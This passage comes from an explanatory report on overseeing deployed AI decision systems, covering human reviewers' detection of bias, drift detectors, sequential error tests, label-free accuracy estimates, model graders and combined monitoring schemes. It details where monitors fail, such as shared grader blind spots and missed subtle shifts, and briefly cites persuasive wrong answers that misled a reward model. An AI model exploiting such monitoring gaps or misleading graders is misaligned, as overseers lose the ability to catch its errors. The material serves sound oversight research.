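Other participants said the recommendations had not been important to them. Severe bias that matched a common stereotype, such as favoring white candidates for high-status jobs, changed this group's choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues think people noticed the familiar bias and resisted it, but missed the unfamiliar one. Some may instead have noticed both and approved of the one that contradicted a stereotype. Either explanation is possible, because the analysis was exploratory and participants rated the AI's quality and importance,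 not its fairness.

The researchers also tested whether thinking about bias beforehand would help. Half of the participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often. But none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so this result alone isn't a good reason for an employer to buy such training.

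### Does displaying the bias change decisions?

Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations they noticed were biased. If noticing bias makes people rely less on a recommendation, an employer could try showing users the bias on the screen. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people in the United States who had to decide whether to grant prisoners parole.

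The participants saw each prisoner's photograph, age, sex, race and criminal record. The researchers adapted the records from the COMPAS data so that reoffending was equally common in every group. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which racial group it was biased against, and which facts contributed to the bias.

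There was no real AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that half were right and neither race nor sex made any difference. They generated the bias charts from random numbers, with half showing high bias and half showing low bias.

Daish and colleagues report that people decided more fairly with the chart than alone. For each participant, they calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white prisoners, and between men and women, then averaged the gaps. The table also shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time about every group.

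| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 59% | 57% |

The fall in the gaps probably has little to do with the chart. Participants made only eight decisions alone, four about each race. Someone who gets three of four right for one race and two of four for the other has a gap of 25 points, even if she has no bias. With 16 decisions about each race, chance differences largely even out. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions. But the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce,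 so there was no measurable bias for the chart to reduce.

Another of their results has a similar problem. They report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% when they had the chart. But half of the prisoners had reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time overall, so more than half of all refusals must have been correct even without AI. The 45% is probably an average of separate percentages for each participant, each based on only a few refusals.

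The agreement figures are better evidence. People followed the AI in 59% of cases without the bias chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chart did not noticeably change how much people relied on the AI overall. They might still have followed it less when the chart showed high bias and more when it showed low bias, which would leave the average unchanged. Researchers would have to compare agreement under the two kinds of chart to find out.

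Many participants also misread the chart, although a short video had explained how to read it. When asked, participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system harder to use with the chart.

### Fairer results without anyone catching the bias

Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more favourable to human reviewers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a database of CVs themselves, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' candidate lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation led to fairer outcomes. These were real searches, so the result deserves more weight than one from an online experiment with invented candidates.

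But people can make an outcome fairer without noticing that the AI was unfair. Suppose a recruiter decides a random share of cases, w, for herself and follows the AI in the rest. The gap between groups in the final decisions is then

w × (her own gap) + (1 − w) × (the AI's gap).

If an AI shortlists 45% of men and 31% of women, the gap is 14 points. A recruiter who decides half of the cases herself, and shortlists men and women at equal rates, reduces the gap to 7 points, even if she doesn't know that the AI favours men. If she favoured women by 14 points, the two biases would cancel and the final list would look fair.

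Something like this may have happened in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the professionals leaned towards women and the generic AI leaned towards men. The call workers in Allegheny County could also have made up for wrong scores without knowing the scores were wrong.

To show that recruiters had caught an AI's bias towards men, researchers would need to know which recommendations the recruiters overruled. A recruiter who decides some cases for herself will overrule the AI about as readily when it ranks a man too low as when it ranks a woman too low. One who has recognised the bias should overrule the AI more often when it ranks a woman too low. This difference matters if the developer later removes the bias, because a recruiter who corrects for it may then overcorrect, while one who judges candidates independently will agree with the AI more often.

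### What users and affected people can find

Users can detect a bias without the developer's help if they can try two inputs and see both results. Imagine a photo app that crops pictures automatically and tends to cut out people with darker skin. Anyone can upload a picture of a lighter-skinned person and a darker-skinned person, see who is left, and post the result. If the app should keep each person half the time but keeps the lighter-skinned one 80% of the time, about 15 pictures are enough to show the bias, by the same formula as before. Other users can repeat the test within minutes. They don't have to wait for ground truth, because the harm is visible in the picture.

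Public tests like this can also raise false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people each try five pictures on a fair app. By chance, about 31 of them will see it keep the lighter-skinned person all five times. If only those 31 post their pictures, the app will look badly biased. People can check the claim by repeating the test on new pictures and counting every result.

Users will probably test first for the biases they have heard of. In the pay-rise experiments, stereotypes affected which patterns people noticed, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that their participants missed a bias because it was unfamiliar. People might take longer to notice a less familiar bias, such as a photo app that cuts out people in wheelchairs.

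A woman whose bank refuses her a loan can't run the same test, because she can't honestly apply again as a man or with another nationality. She also sees only her own result, while the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw two applicants side by side, with a grade for each characteristic.

Refused borrowers can't tell whether a bank refuses one group more often just by sharing their stories, because they don't know how many people from each group it accepted. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them from group B and the rest from group A, and the bank refuses 20% of group A and 30% of group B. It refuses 160 people from group A and 60 from group B, so if every refused borrower joins an online forum, 27% of the members will be from group B. That percentage would be the same if the bank refused both groups at the same rate and 27% of its applicants were from group B. The members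 can't distinguish these cases without knowing how many people from each group applied. Even then, they would need to know about applicants' incomes and debts to judge whether a difference in refusal rates was fair.

Outsiders can find such a gap when somebody gives them the records, as in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. According to Daish and colleagues, who reused the data, it covers people arrested in Broward County and includes their risk scores, criminal histories, race and sex, and whether they went on to reoffend. Each defendant knew only her own score, but the journalists had everyone's results, so they could compare error rates between Black and white defendants.

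Job applicants such as Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, rarely have such data. Wilson and colleagues, citing research from 2020, say independent fairness audits of hiring systems are very rare and companies' own statements about fairness are often vague.

### Missing a bias, deferring to it and sharing it

A reviewer who accepts a discriminatory recommendation may not have noticed the bias, may have noticed it but deferred to the AI, or may share it. An employer could find out which by having her decide some cases without the AI and asking her separately which group she thinks the AI favours.

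| | Her choices without the AI | Her answer about the AI | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't see the bias | Even-handed | Wrong, or "neither group" | Results sorted by group |
| She sees it and defers | Even-handed | Correct | Authority and clear rules for overruling |
| She shares it | Biased in the same direction | Correct or not | Checks on her final decisions |

Wilson's participants seem not to have noticed the bias. They were even-handed when they decided without the AI, and nobody had warned them that its recommendations might be biased. The researchers didn't ask whether they had noticed, so we can't rule out that a few saw the bias and deferred to the AI anyway.

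The Italian professionals' choices look more like deference. On their own, they treated Italian applicants no worse than German ones. With the generic AI's help they chose fewer Italians, even though the researchers had told them that it took nationality into account. But participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, so some of the Italian professionals may not have taken in the warning. In the interviews, professionals asked for more guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether its decisions had been right. Without either, a reviewer who suspects discrimination has to set her own judgement against a system her employer chose.

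The German professionals already preferred German applicants before any AI was involved. The generic AI's recommendations also favored Germans, so these reviewers had nothing they wanted to correct. Replacing it with the fair AI did not change their preference. An employer who tested only the fair AI would have found no nationality bias, even though the final decisions still disadvantaged Italians.

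## What do automated monitors catch, and what do they miss?

Automated monitors are programs that track an AI system's inputs, outputs or errors and raise an alarm when something changes. They keep complete records and don't get tired, so they should be better than people at detecting that a rate has changed. But a program can count errors only if it has the correct answers, which researchers call labels. The main kinds of monitor differ in how they deal with missing labels.

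| Monitor | What it calculates | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring against ground truth | The share of outputs that are wrong | Labels for recent outputs | Errors in cases without labels |
| Drift detector | Whether inputs or outputs differ from earlier ones | Earlier data | A change in the correct answers |
| Label-free accuracy estimate | A predicted error rate | Old labels and an assumption about what changed | Changes that break the assumption |
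| Fairness measure | A rate for each group | Group membership, often labels too | Gaps between groups that nobody recorded |
| Model grader | Another model's verdict on each output | A capable model | Mistakes that both models make |

### Scoring against the ground truth

If labels are available, the monitor counts the errors, but labels often come late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that a bank may learn of a loan default only months after it made the loan. A company can avoid the delay by running its system every day on test questions with known answers, but this reveals only faults that affect those questions. Anthropic's tests missed several faults that its users noticed.

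Checking an ordinary test every day would also cause too many false alarms, as with the manager's Friday totals. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a sequential test, which people can check after every output without this problem.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose an employer tolerates an error rate of up to 10%. The monitor starts with one point, doubles its points after each wrong output, and multiplies them by 8/9 after each correct one. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

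0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the points don't grow on average. At lower error rates they tend to shrink. Probability theory guarantees that such a total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20 points, the chance that it will ever raise a false one is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm comes after about 75 scored outputs on average. A single test planned in advance would need 69, by the same formula as before, so continuous checking costs little here.

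Podkopaev and Ramdas's full test doesn't require a fixed limit such as 10%. It uses labelled data from before deployment to calculate U, a figure that the old error rate is unlikely to exceed. As new labels arrive, it calculates Lₜ, a figure that the average error rate since deployment is unlikely to be below. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase in errors that the employer will tolerate. If U is 7% and ε is five percentage points, the alarm comes only when there is strong evidence that the error rate exceeds 12%. The test ignores harmless shifts because it tracks errors instead of inputs. It works for any kind of shift, as long as the cases are independent and each error has a bounded cost.

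The researchers tested the monitor on a model that reads handwritten digits, using several kinds of distortion. Only one, which moved the digit within the image, consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten points they tolerated. That distortion arguably looks the least harmful to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently harmed the model's performance enough to trigger an alarm.

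The test needs labels, although they can arrive late or in batches. It can also be slow to detect a new problem in an old system because it tracks the average since deployment. If the system makes 5% errors for 1,000 outputs and 25% after that, the average reaches 15% only after another 1,000 outputs. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every output and raising an alarm when any test does. But this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 20 outputs apart on average.

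With a five-point tolerance, the test would also miss the effect of the new recording app in the earlier example, which raised the overall error rate by only 1.5 points. The employer would have to test group B separately to find the problem.

### Detecting a change without labels

Drift detectors don't have to wait for labels because they test whether the data have changed. The simplest ones compare two periods to see whether the distribution of an input, such as applicants' ages, or an output, such as their scores, has shifted.

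*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for complex inputs such as camera images. A small model takes one old input and one new one, in random order, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time on average. The detector multiplies a running total by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 100. The total works like the points in the sequential test, and the threshold of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

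If the small model guesses right 80% of the time, the alarm comes after about 27 inputs on average. But the total tends to shrink unless more than 62% of the guesses are right, so the detector could miss a subtle shift indefinitely. In experiments with a simulated aircraft and a small robot, the detector caught gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method, and always before a failure.

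Luo and colleagues argue that it is better to watch inputs than results because the warning can come before any harm. A bolt may loosen for weeks while the machine works normally, then fall out. This is a good argument when a false alarm causes little trouble and a failure is dangerous. But many shifts in the inputs do no harm. Leest and colleagues say engineers rely on drift measures even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. If the hiring manager gets an alert every time applicants buy better microphones, she may stop reading the alerts.

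Output monitors have a similar problem. In the earlier example of label shift, an output monitor would have detected the drop in selections from group B, but couldn't have shown whether the system was wrong about more people.

### Changes in the reasons for a prediction

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, try to separate shifts that affect a model from those that don't. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. They then train a second program to distinguish old sets of these values from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the method detects no shift.

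Suppose a hiring system adds an applicant's test result to an interview result. Last year's applicants did better in the interview, and this year's do better in the test. The totals may look the same, so an output monitor finds nothing, even though the test now contributes more to the total than the interview does. If the only change is in an input that the model ignores, an input monitor may raise an alarm even though each input's contribution stays the same.

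In one experiment with artificial data, two inputs each kept the same distribution but became slightly correlated with each other. Tests on each input separately found no difference between 50,000 old cases and 50,000 new ones, but tests on how much each input contributed to the model's predictions found a very clear difference. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether people had a commute longer than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from elsewhere in the United States. The inputs' contributions changed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status.

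This shows an engineer where to look, but not whether the model has become less accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a fall in performance or detect concept shift, where the correct answer for the same input changes. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), found that explanations differed after such a change, but it compared two models, the second trained on the new correct answers. A single fixed model that receives the same inputs gives the same explanations, even if its answers are now wrong.

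### Why unlabelled data can't reveal accuracy

This limit applies to every monitor that has no new labels. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 60 sound confident and 40 sound quiet. The hiring system accepts the confident ones and rejects the quiet ones. Now consider two possible worlds with exactly the same recordings:

| | The job is the same as last year | The job has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and qualified | 54 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
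| Quiet and qualified | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Correct decisions | 54 + 36 = 90 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

The inputs, scores, explanations and confidence levels are identical in both worlds. Any program that uses only these will give the same estimate of accuracy in both, so its estimate must be wrong by 20 points or more in at least one world. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The manager might do better if she knows the job has changed, but that information isn't in the recordings.

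Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that calculating any given model's accuracy on new data without labels requires assumptions strong enough to determine P(Y|X), the link between inputs and correct answers. This makes the calculation as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data.

An engineer can estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without labelling them if one of two common assumptions holds. The first, covariate shift, is that the probability of each correct answer for a given input, P(Y|X), has stayed the same. The engineer can then give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, provided the old data include every kind of case that now occurs. The second, label shift, is that the distribution of inputs for each correct answer, P(X|Y), has stayed the same. The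 engineer can then work out how common each correct answer has become and adjust for that.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 50 of last year's 100 applicants were qualified, and the system accepted 40 of them and 5 of the other 50, so it was 85% accurate. This year, it accepts 31 of 100 applicants, and the employer has no other data.

- If an accepted applicant is as likely to be qualified as last year, and so is a rejected one, 40/45 of the acceptances and 45/55 of the rejections are correct. Accuracy has fallen to 84%.
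- If the system still accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, 30 of the 100 must be qualified. Accuracy has risen to 87%.

Nothing in the new data shows which is true. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can work for every kind of shift.

### Estimates that usually work

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, called Average Thresholded Confidence, for estimating a model's error rate on new cases. If the model was wrong on 10% of old labelled cases, the engineer finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fell below. If 18% of new cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 18%. The method assumes that the share of cases below that level still matches the share the model gets wrong.

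Across many tests on images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, and often within a few points of the true figure. They were less accurate when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, like new breeds in the class "dog". The table shows the average error in percentage points for four collections of photographs.

| Collection | Familiar subtypes, altered images | Unfamiliar subtypes |
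|---|---|---|
| 13 broad classes | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 30 broad classes | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| 17 classes of living things | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects | 10.3 | 18.3 |

An estimate that is typically off by 18 points is useless for detecting a five-point decline. It is also least reliable on new cases, which are when an employer would most want to check the system.

Another method trains two models on the same data and uses how often they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. When Garg and colleagues tested this on digits from other sources, the estimate was wrong by 24 percentage points on average. The method can't detect an error when both models make the same mistake. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses disagreement, but tries to ignore harmless shifts in the data. It proves that its method detects harmful shifts, though this guarantee also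 depends on assumptions about how the data have changed.

### Did the people change, or did the data break?

Leest and colleagues show how much a wrong assumption can matter, using the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, more of them are likely to cancel. But recorded listening can also fall while subscribers are as loyal as before, because a database fails to match users to their activity and fills in zeros, much as the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County did.

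The researchers compared two ways of estimating the model's performance. One gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes the people have changed. The other matches new records to old ones and reuses the old labels, which assumes only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's warnings that are right with the share of departures it predicts.

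| What changed | Reweighting old cases | Reusing old labels |
|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database failed | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Their own method reproduces both changes on old data whose labels are known. If 60% of ages are now missing, it deletes ages from the old records at the same rate. It then reweights those records to match today's subscribers, using only the data that the fault hasn't affected, and runs the model on them. Across 12 public datasets with missing data, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change.

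The method can also estimate how much repairing a fault would improve the predictions. In a 12-week demonstration, the researchers introduced five faults while labels took 37 days to arrive. The largest fault in week 6 was a failed match that affected many subscribers' profiles, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. Correcting a less conspicuous change in the payment data would have helped most.

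In week 8, however, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The faults they had introduced weren't the cause. They had simulated those faults and, in most experiments, assumed that engineers had already identified them, so the method may do less well with real faults.

### Language models as graders

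A language model can supply missing labels by grading another system's outputs. It can grade thousands of outputs for less than people would charge, but its grades may be wrong.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct for this with a few true labels. In its basic form, their estimate is

error rate = grader's rate on unlabelled outputs + (true rate − grader's rate on labelled outputs).

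Suppose the grader marks 8% of 1,500 unlabelled outputs as wrong. On 100 labelled outputs it marks 6% as wrong, but the true figure is 11%. Adding this five-point shortfall to the 8% gives an estimate of 13%. On average the estimate is right however poor the grader is, but a good grader makes it more precise, which allows an earlier alarm. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) also combines the two kinds of data, to avoid relying on unlabelled data alone.

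Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on a small language model that answered exam and general-knowledge questions. At each step, the monitor received one output with a true label and 15 without. The questions got harder after step 200, and the model's error rate had passed the limit by step 280. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the true labels, raised an alarm at about step 530. The new monitor raised one at step 509 on average with the weakest grader, and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. So even the strongest grader cut the delay by only about a third. In a test on images, letting the model grade itself moved the alarm from step 790 to 760.

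These graders are no longer among the strongest models, so a current one might save more time. But the researchers checked the grades against known answers to test questions and didn't compare the graders with human experts, so the results don't show that a model can replace an expert when the answer is a matter of judgement.

A high rate of agreement with experts wouldn't show that either, because when errors are rare, a grader that approves everything will agree with the experts most of the time. An employer should measure a grader by its hit rate and false-alarm rate, as with the manager.

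A grader is probably more consistent than people. If its weights, settings and instructions are fixed, it shouldn't become stricter over time the way voters on Chatbot Arena did. But if the employer uses a product whose underlying model changes without notice, a new version may grade more strictly and make the system appear to have got worse. The employer can check for this with frozen references, as with human judges.

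Graders may also miss the same errors as the system, especially if they were trained on similar data or receive the same incomplete information. If the hiring system and its grader both receive only the transcript, neither can detect a transcription error. The same wrong answers can also mislead both graders and people. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, persuasive wrong answers misled the reward model and many readers.

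### When the labels are wrong or missing

All of these methods treat the labels as correct, even when the labels record biased decisions, as they did at the British medical school. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified. The managers who label the data mark ten of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified. A system that copies the managers' decisions will have a measured accuracy of 100% and no measured gap in error rates, although it rejects a fifth of group B's qualified applicants.

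If the vendor then corrects the bias, the system will accept those ten people, and the monitor will count them as ten new errors. Measured accuracy will fall to 95% and the false-positive rate for group B will rise from zero to 17%, which may trigger an alarm even though the system has become fairer.

Other labels never arrive, such as those for rejected applicants. The system in the earlier example accepts 40 of 50 qualified applicants and 5 of 50 unqualified ones. It could start to reject twice as many qualified applicants, 20 instead of 10.

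| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Error rate among those accepted | 11% | 14% |
| Error rate among all applicants | 15% | 25% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 40% |

A monitor that has data only on the people hired will measure a rise of three points, which is within a five-point tolerance. A model grader would not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues' correction works only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs, and the people an employer hires are not a random sample of its applicants. To measure the false-negative rate, the employer would need to assess some rejected applicants in another way.

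### Fairness measures need to know who is in each group

A program can calculate selection rates and error rates for every recorded group in seconds, but it still needs enough cases from each group. Running more comparisons also makes a false alarm more likely. If an employer runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

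An employer with no record of group membership could guess it from names, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and hide part of the gap. Suppose the system selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the guesses are wrong for one person in five in each group, regardless of whether the system selected them. The measured rates will then be

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 31% = 42.2% for group A, and
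0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 45% = 33.8% for group B.

The true ratio is 0.69, which falls short of the 80% rule. The measured ratio is just over 0.80, so the system passes.

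## How can human and automated monitoring be combined?

Programs keep good totals but often lack correct answers to count. Reviewers can supply answers, but some will be wrong, and the share that are wrong can change from month to month. A combined scheme therefore has to test the reviewers while they test the system. For the interview-scoring system, it could work like this:

1. Each week, a program draws a random sample of all scores, including those of rejected applicants.
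2. A reviewer watches each recording and writes down her own verdict. Only then does she see the system's score and decide whether to flag it.
3. The program mixes in old recordings that a panel has already assessed with care. It shows some with a wrong score and the rest with the right one, to measure her hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, F.
4. Some of these recordings return months later as frozen references, to show whether reviewers' standards have moved.
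5. The program totals the results for each group of applicants.
6. When somebody complains, staff link the complaint to the logged recording, score and software version.
7. Before the system goes into use, the employer writes down which results will stop it.

Reviewing only a sample of decisions has two drawbacks, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Reviewers find mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect, and they may never correct mistakes that affect people outside the sample. The EDPS suggests checking a larger share of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

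When reviewers check a larger share of the cases the system is unsure about, their sample is unrepresentative, so the monitoring program has to correct for it. Suppose the system scores 1,000 applicants and is unsure about 100 of them. Reviewers check 50 of those and find 20 wrong scores, then check 50 of the other 900 and find one. The error rate in the sample is 21%, but weighting each group's error rate by its share of applicants gives an estimate of 5.8% for all applicants (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%).

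In this scheme, the reviewer writes down a verdict first so that the program can count how often it differs from the system's. A rise in disagreement then shows up even if the reviewer goes on to abandon her own view. Writing down a verdict first didn't, however, make the physicians in the heart-sound experiment more accurate.

Complaints can help identify which cases to check, although they can't show the error rate. If several applicants say that their recordings were cut short, the program can draw a new sample of short recordings. The EDPS recommends appeals, feedback forms and anonymous reporting for this purpose.

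The employer needs to set the stopping rule early because, as Langer and colleagues point out, people can justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible in hindsight. The rule might be to stop the system when a test that allows for repeated checks gives strong evidence that more than 10% of scores are wrong.

### Correcting the count

Rearranging the earlier formula for a reviewer's flag rate, q = eH + (1 − e)F, gives an estimate of the system's error rate, e:

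estimated error rate = (q − F) / (H − F).

If the manager flags 16% of ordinary outputs, and the test recordings show that H is 0.70 and F is 0.10, the estimate is 0.06/0.60, or 10%. If she has started flagging more readily, so that H is 0.75 and F is 0.13, the same flag rate gives an estimate of 0.03/0.62, or about 5%. The correction can therefore distinguish a worse system from a stricter reviewer. The flag rate must exclude the test recordings.

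The formula works only if reviewers treat the test recordings as they treat ordinary ones. In every row below, the system's true error rate is 10% and the manager flags 16% of its outputs:

| Test recordings | Measured H | Measured F | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like ordinary ones | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Planted errors too obvious | 90% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Planted errors too subtle | 40% | 10% | 20% |
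| Correct scores too obviously correct | 70% | 5% | 17% |

An employer could plant real errors that somebody caught in the past, which are more realistic than invented ones. But because somebody caught them, they are probably easier to find than the errors everybody missed.

The formula also fails when H is close to F. For the manager, a one-point change in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.7 points. For a reviewer with an H of 15% and an F of 10%, the same change moves it by 20 points. If H equals F, a reviewer's flags contain no information about the error rate.

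Even good test recordings leave a lot of uncertainty if there are too few. Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 ordinary outputs, 50 planted errors and 200 scores known to be correct. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 10% runs from about 2% to 18%. Most of that uncertainty comes from F, because most outputs are good and a small error in F applies to all of them. With 1,000 known correct scores, the interval narrows to about 5% to 15%. Collecting that many is feasible for a team of reviewers but not for a manager who checks ten cases a week.

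To compare groups, the employer has to measure H and F separately for each group. Suppose the system is wrong about 5% of applicants in both groups, but the manager flags scores more readily in group B, where her H is 78% and her F is 15%. She will flag 13% of group A's scores and 18% of group B's. If the program uses her group A rates for both groups, it will estimate that 14% of group B's scores are wrong. If it uses her group B rates for group B, it will correctly estimate 5%.

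### What people have tried

Security staff who screen X-ray images already work with a kind of planted error. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a technology that inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. It is meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure their performance. However, screeners could learn to recognise planted items, which would make H too high. In hiring, staff would have to remove the test recordings before anyone acted on the scores.

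Planted errors would also help auditors interpret high rates of agreement between reviewers and a system. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS says this high rate raises doubts about whether the officers judged independently. But if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, officers who caught every error and raised no false alarms would also follow 95% of them. The share of planted errors they caught would distinguish these officers from ones who approved nearly everything.

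| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Sampling at random | EDPS proposes safeguards but reports no test of them |
| Judging first | Laboratory test with physicians, with no overall gain in accuracy |
| Planting errors | Common in experiments, and in use in X-ray screening, where people look for threats and not for AI mistakes |
| Repeating frozen references | Chen and colleagues applied the idea afterwards to real votes on Chatbot Arena |
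| Totalling by group | ProPublica did this with real COMPAS records |
| Linking complaints to logs | Anthropic used reproducible reports from users to find faults in 2026 |
| Setting a stopping rule | Podkopaev and Ramdas tested alarms on stored data |

None of this tests the whole scheme in the field. The correction formula follows from the definitions of H and F, but only a workplace trial could show whether employers can plant errors realistic enough to use it.

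Another option is to have two people judge important cases, either one after the other or separately, as EDPS recommends. If two managers each flag 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, work separately and make unrelated mistakes, at least one of them will flag 91% of bad outputs and 19% of good ones. Both will flag 49% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones. An employer could take another look at cases that either manager flags and immediately overturn scores that both flag.

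### Who acts on the results

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers follow the system over many outputs, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. People in each layer repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

For example, if an applicant's first language is not English and the recording is poor, the hiring manager sees a warning about the audio and the transcript, ignores the score, assesses the applicant herself and reports the case. The technician then checks whether suitability scores have shifted for similar applicants, and can stop the scoring module. If the pattern is unfair, compliance officers can also stop the module and suggest a remedy.

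The warning tool in this example monitors the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the applicant actually said. Calculating it requires a correct transcript, which the employer won't have for most applicants. So the tool can only estimate the rate, and its estimates may be least accurate for the accents the system transcribes worst. People could check this by transcribing a random sample of recordings from each language group.

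Gaube and colleagues didn't test this example in a company. They set no numerical limit for intervening and leave the decision to each overseer's training and discretion. That is reasonable for a single applicant, whose circumstances may be unusual. But relying on discretion when there is a gap between groups adds to a risk they identified, that two people share a responsibility and neither acts.

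### What an overseer needs

An overseer can have good data and still be unable to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects, for example by inviting someone with a low score.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response.
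- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects.

The first three conditions make her morally responsible for reducing the risk. The fourth matters because a responsible person may still not want to do the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who is supposed to prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. Her two duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable.

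People with formal authority to overrule a system may not be able to do so in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could officially overrule it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring a report after each override can also deter people, who may let a bad output pass if they can't easily explain their objection.

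The four conditions are conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. The scheme above could partly answer this for epistemic access, because H and F measure how much a reviewer can tell from a single case.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies many hiring systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as the circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system.

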